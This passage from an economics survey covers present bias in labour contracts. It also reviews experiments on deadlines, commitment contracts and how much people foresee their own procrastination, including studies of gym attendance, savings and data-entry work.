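An employer often can't tell whether poor results reflect low effort or bad luck. In an extension to their 2017 paper, Englmaier and colleagues find that a firm can still exploit a naive worker then by offering the career only after a success. Hernández and Possamaï (2023), in *Time-inconsistent contract theory*, study a sophisticated worker who chooses effort continuously until a final date T. The firm sees only the worker's output, which also depends on luck.

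In their simplest example, neither side minds risk, the cost of effort is half its square, and the firm pays everything at T. Let f(t) be the weight that the worker gives to something t ahead. The best contract pays

C + ∫₀ᵀ s(t) dX_t,

where C is a constant, dX_t is the output added at time t, and s(t) is the worker's share of it. In this example, the share works out as

s(t) = f(T) / [f(t) f(T − t)].

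Under exponential discounting, f(t) times f(T − t) equals f(T), so the share is always 1. The worker in effect buys the whole output for a fixed fee, and their pay depends only on total output. Under any other discounting, the share changes over time, so two workers with the same total output can earn different amounts depending on when they produced it.

Suppose the worker discounts in a continuous version of the β-δ model, in which the extra weight on the present fades gradually. If β = 0.8 and the job is long, the worker's share of output starts at 1, rises to about 1.25 in the middle and returns to 1 at the end. In the middle, the worker exerts effort now for pay that is far away, so the firm has to pay 1/β times as much for each unit of output to offset the bias. Near the end, pay is almost immediate, so there is little bias to offset. At the start, the firm asks for less effort, because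 the worker gives that effort full weight when deciding whether to sign.

The worker's effort at time t is f(T)/f(t), so a time-consistent worker works harder as payday approaches. With β-δ discounting, effort starts at only about β times that of a time-consistent worker with the same long-run discount rate, and catches up once the extra weight on the present has faded. A lower β means more postponement. A sophisticated worker still procrastinates here, because they would demand so much pay for early effort that the firm has no reason to insist on it.

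Hernández and Possamaï find the opposite under hyperbolic discounting, where a payoff t away has weight (1 + at)^(−γ/a). Raising a moves preferences further from time consistency and makes the sophisticated worker put in more effort early on. They conclude that sophistication can help overcome procrastination. But raising a while keeping γ fixed also makes the worker more patient about distant payoffs. With their values of T = 50 and γ = 0.0575, a worker with a = 4 gives the final payment a weight of 0.93 at the start, compared with 0.06 under exponential discounting. Much of the extra early effort therefore comes from this greater patience.

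Linear contracts are a classic optimal solution for workers who discount exponentially or not at all, but they may not be optimal when preferences are time-inconsistent. Hernández and Possamaï consider a firm and a worker who both dislike risk. A contract linear in final output is still best if the worker discounts the utility of income net of effort. If the worker instead discounts the income itself before evaluating it, the best contract they find within a restricted class is linear only if there is no discounting.

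## Experiments on deadlines, commitment and self-knowledge

The contracts in the previous sections depend on how strongly people favour the present and how much of that bias they foresee. Experimenters measure the bias by asking people to make the same choice twice, once in advance and once when the moment arrives. They measure foresight by also asking people to predict the later choice.

### Why choices over money mislead

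Early experiments asked people to choose between sums of money at different dates. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that these choices reveal nothing about time preferences unless the person is short of cash. Suppose the choice is between $18 today and $20 in three weeks. Someone who wants to spend $18 tonight can borrow it, wait for the $20 and still come out ahead if the loan costs less than $2. So the choice should depend on the interest rate, not on β. In practice many people don't pick the option that would make them richest, and O'Donoghue and Rabin regard the explanation as an open question.

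Trust also affects the results, because a person who doubts that the experimenter will pay next month will take the money today. Delaying every payment by a week removes this difference in trust, but then no payment is immediate, so present bias can't show up.

### Measuring the bias with work

People can't save or borrow tedious work as they can money. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) recruited 102 students at Berkeley to transcribe blurry Greek letters and complete rows of Tetris over several weeks. Each task took about a minute. In week 1, the students divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates. At one rate, each task they did in week 2 removed one and a half from week 3. In week 2 they made the same decisions again, but the earlier work was due that day. The experimenters then drew one decision at random and enforced it. Everyone who finished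 received $100 in week 7, so how the students divided the tasks didn't change their pay.

In week 1, the 80 students in the analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2, but when week 2 came they cut this to 24.1. The estimated β is 0.89. According to the fitted model, a student who had planned to do 25 tasks in each of two weeks would do about 21.5 in the first and leave 28.5 for the second. Of the students, 56 per cent were present-biased about work and 29 per cent had the opposite bias.

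The same students also divided money between dates, and received any immediate payment in cash in the laboratory. For money, β was between 0.97 and 0.99. A student's bias over work was almost unrelated to their bias over money (correlation −0.05). The version that Augenblick and colleagues published in 2015 also reports limited bias over money. A meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) similarly found that other experiments asking people to divide a budget between dates often showed no statistically significant present bias when they used money, but usually did when they used effort.

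Experiments that carry out only one randomly drawn decision may hide some of the bias. In the Berkeley experiment, each week 2 decision had only a 9 per cent chance of taking effect, and people may feel little temptation to avoid work that will probably never happen. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. If this holds generally, most laboratory experiments understate the bias in everyday decisions, such as whether to go to the gym tonight.

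*Task completion without commitment* (2024) found less delay than the theory predicts. Its 82 participants had to do a set of chores once, on one of two or three days, and the number of chores depended on the day, a choice close to Akerlof's package. When they had two days to choose from, participants did the chores on the earlier one 78 per cent of the time. They did so 52 per cent of the time even when waiting would have meant fewer chores. The β-δ model can fit this behaviour only with a β above 1. People may like to get a task started, which would offset some of their present bias. Participants also had to log in every day and received a reminder each morning, which may have made starting easier than it is at home.

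### How much of the bias people foresee

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, studied 100 people over seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted their own future choices. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a β of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias, which corresponds to a β̂ of about 0.97 or 0.98, close to complete naivety.

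A recent online experiment, which 115 people completed, found more self-knowledge than Augenblick and Rabin's study. It lasted three days and paid everyone on the third, which let the researchers separate the effect of immediate work from that of immediate pay. Participants chose 4.2 fewer tasks for the current day than for later days, and predicted a gap of 3.1. They showed little or no bias over money. The researchers also found that assuming the same β for work and money, as Augenblick and Rabin did, makes people look more self-aware than they are, so the two studies disagree even more than their estimates suggest. The shorter horizon may have made prediction easier.

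Outside the laboratory, *Who Chooses Commitment* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) estimated both numbers for 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members predicted how often they would go over the next four weeks for payments of $0 to $12 per visit. The researchers then paid some of them at randomly chosen rates and counted their visits.

To estimate β̂, Carrera and colleagues used much the same method that Allcott and colleagues used with payday borrowers. They compared what members would pay for a higher reward with what those members expected to collect from it, and treated any excess as the value members placed on getting themselves to go more often. On average, members valued each additional visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00, so they were aware of their bias, but they also overestimated their attendance, so they underestimated it.

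| Study | Activity | β | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | Transcription and Tetris | 0.89 | Not measured |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Transcription | 0.83 | About 0.97–0.98 |
| Three-day online experiment | Transcription | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Carrera and colleagues | Going to the gym | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The gym members foresaw about a third of their bias, whereas payday borrowers foresaw nearly all of theirs. Information can help people foresee more of their bias. Carrera and colleagues showed some members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate how often they will go. This lowered the members' average β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78.

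People may misjudge more than their own present bias. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) found that present bias could not explain all the inconsistency in their participants' choices. Their results are consistent with people being optimistic about how much time they will have, which could also explain why gym members overestimate how often they will go. People who are optimistic in this way will see no reason to pay for commitment.

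### Deadlines that people set for themselves

A sophisticated student should welcome an early deadline and finish more work because of it. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) seemed to confirm both predictions. In their first study, some executive MBA students could choose their own due dates for written assignments, with a penalty for lateness, and 73 per cent of them set at least one early deadline. In their second, students earned up to $10 for proofreading over three weeks, and all of those who could choose their deadlines set at least one early. Students without deadlines performed worst.

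Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, also found that many students want deadlines, but did not find that deadlines help. The 278 students, at New York University, had to alphabetize long lists of words. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. The table shows the percentage of lists that students completed.

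| | No early deadlines | Evenly spaced deadlines | Students could set their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 45.6% | – | 57.1% |
| Three lists | 47.0% | 40.6% | 36.8% |

The difference for one list isn't statistically significant. With three lists, students who could set their own deadlines completed significantly fewer lists than students who had no deadlines, and earned about $4.60 less on average. Between a third and three fifths of the students who could set deadlines, depending on the session, had set an early one for the first list.

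The deadlines failed because students made mistakes that took time to find. The software told them that a list contained an error but not where it was. Students who started a list a few hours before the deadline had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing it, compared with at least 70 per cent for those who started a week or more ahead. Early deadlines left less time for corrections. Of the students who gave up on the first list, 92 per cent never tried the second. Beforehand, students had put their chance of finishing all three lists at 83 to 90 per cent.

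In Kleinberg and Oren's example, a student needs a deadline to finish a course, but always completes a project after deciding to do it. If an attempt can fail, however, a deadline that prevents procrastination also removes the time to try again.

Several differences may explain the conflict with Ariely and Wertenbroch. Their students could hand in late work with a penalty, while Bisin and Hyndman's lost the whole payment if they were late. Alphabetizing also takes less skill than writing or proofreading, and Bisin and Hyndman's students had to finish a list within two hours of opening it, so they could not spread the effort over several days.

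The original evidence is also weaker than it looks. Bisin and Hyndman reanalysed the data from the first study and found no significant improvement on the assignments with deadlines. The improvement was in final grades, which included other work. In the second study, students with deadlines performed better but disliked the task more.

A study by Burger, Charness and Lynham is also evidence against deadlines. They paid students to spend 75 hours studying in a monitored room over five weeks. Requiring some of them to complete a set number of hours each week, such as 15 in the first, did not raise the share who finished.

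Bisin and Hyndman also found that present-biased students put off a single list but not a series of three, which suggests that repeated work prompts people to control themselves. This result is less secure than the completion rates. Bisin and Hyndman used survey answers to predict which students would set a deadline, and treated those students as present-biased. If people set deadlines for other reasons, the classification is wrong.

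### Commitment at work, in savings and in smoking

*Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) provides the best case for commitment contracts. It reports a 13-month experiment with data-entry workers at an office in Mysore, India. Workers earned 0.03 rupees for each correctly entered field. On randomly chosen days they could set themselves a target, and if they missed it they earned half the usual rate for everything they had entered. A worker who set a target of 5,000 fields and entered 4,900 earned 73.50 rupees instead of 147. Reaching the target brought no bonus, so a time-consistent worker had no reason to set one.

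The 102 workers set targets 36 per cent of the time, and doing so raised their output by about 6 per cent. The same increase would have taken an 18 per cent rise in the piece rate. In the β-δ model, this means that β is at most 1/1.18, or about 0.85, since the targets had the same effect as an 18 per cent pay rise and offset at least part of the bias.

Kaur and colleagues also assigned workers to different weekly paydays. Output was 8 per cent higher on payday than at the start of the pay cycle. Workers whose output rose more than average as payday approached were 49 per cent more likely to set targets. This link strengthened with experience, and after two months most of the workers who set targets were those who needed them. Workers' choices between cash payments at different dates, the traditional laboratory measure, did not predict either the rise in output or target-setting well.

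Two results fit the theory less well. If each day is one period, the β-δ model predicts a jump in output on payday, but output rose steadily through the week. The model also predicts that workers would be keener to set a target the evening before than on the morning itself, when work was closer, but they were equally likely to set one at either time. Kaur and colleagues suggest that uncertainty from slow networks and long commutes made workers cautious the night before. When there was less uncertainty, workers did set more targets in the evening.

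Commitment is less popular when people have to risk their own money. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent accepted, but smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not. That is a large effect if it came entirely from the smokers who signed up.

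Commitment can also backfire. John's *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment with a Philippine bank in which low-income customers could choose a savings plan and their own penalty for abandoning it. Savings at the bank rose substantially on average, but 55 per cent of the customers who signed up defaulted and lost money. John suggests they may have chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. The partially naive agent in the reservation example made the same mistake.

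### What signing a commitment reveals

Economists often treat demand for commitment as proof that people know about their present bias. Carrera and colleagues tested this by offering gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made a set number of visits over the next four weeks. The second option is a commitment contract, because it can pay less than the first but never more. When the requirement was 8 visits, 64 per cent of members chose it, compared with 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16.

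The researchers then offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only to members who went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, although few people need help to go to the gym less. Carrera and colleagues report in the published version that about half of the people who signed up to go more also signed up to go less. Present bias can't explain both choices, and the researchers found no sign that members had confused the two contracts.

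Random mistakes can explain the pattern because they don't cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. Suppose 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the wrong option. Then 14 per cent will sign, and only about a third of them will want the contract. Social pressure may also lead people to sign contracts they don't want, because some like to say yes or assume that a researcher would offer them only something useful.

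Knowing about one's present bias can even be a reason to refuse a commitment contract. Suppose a gym visit brings a later benefit of 10, and the effort it takes that day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. Under the contract, a member who stays at home loses 4.

| What the member expects | β̂ = 1 | β̂ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Days they go without the contract | 50% | 30% |
| Days they go with the contract | 70% | 42% |
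| Average penalty | 1.20 | 2.32 |
| Change in well-being from signing | −1.60 | −1.98 |

Both members should refuse, but the one who knows about their bias has more reason to, because that member expects to pay the penalty more often. In the gym experiment, the information that lowered members' β̂ also made them less likely to choose a contract to go more often. Sophisticated people want commitment mainly when they can predict how much effort the task will take, as the reservation simulations also suggested.

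Members randomly given the 12-visit contract made 3.5 more visits. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that the people who chose the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, depending on the requirement. Many missed the requirement and forfeited the $80. Others put off going and then crammed in visits at the end of the month. A payment for every visit, offered to all members, would produce the same increase in attendance at a lower cost to society. The best payment would be about $7.54 per visit.

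A designer who treats demand for commitment as a sign of sophistication may therefore harm some people by offering them commitment contracts, and may also sort customers badly. In Eliaz and Spiegler's casino, the commitment contract attracts the customers who know themselves best. If many people choose it by accident, the casino learns much less about them, and it can no longer assume that those who turn the contract down are naive.

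Demand for commitment isn't always noise, however. In the Berkeley experiment, 59 per cent of students chose to make their earlier decisions more likely to count when this was free. In the first weeks, these students had cut the work due that day by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 for the others. But 91 per cent preferred flexibility if commitment cost them 25 cents. The students had done the tasks for three weeks before they chose, and the workers in Mysore had trained under the target contract, whereas the gym members had no such practice. Experience may make the choice to commit informative, so a designer could let people try a contract before treating their choice as evidence. Offering the reverse contract to a small group would show how much of the demand is noise.

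### Which assumptions hold up

The evidence supports a β below 1 for unpleasant work, as the models of projects, gyms and teams assume, but not the use of the same β for money, as in loan and wage models that treat a payment as an immediate loss of well-being. The evidence for endless delay on a one-off task is also weaker than Akerlof's story suggests, since some people hurry to finish such tasks.

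It is less clear how sharply "now" differs from "later". O'Donoghue and Rabin note that people show little inconsistency in experiments where every payoff lies in the future, as the β-δ model predicts. The steady rise in output before payday suggests a more gradual change. The estimated bias also depends on the length of a period in the model. If a person makes 30 daily decisions with a small bias in each, a model that treats the month as a single decision will estimate a very large bias.

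Partial naivety describes most groups better than full naivety or full sophistication, but no single β̂ is right for all of them. The share of the bias that people foresee ranges from less than a fifth in one laboratory study to nearly all among payday borrowers. Designs that depend on the exact value of β̂ therefore require measuring it among the people they will serve.

The least supported assumption is that people choose the contract they expect to be best. Nearly every screening result relies on it, but the gym members who signed up both to exercise more and to exercise less violated it. Models of deadlines also usually assume that people know how much effort a task will take and will succeed if they try, but neither was true of students correcting long lists of words.
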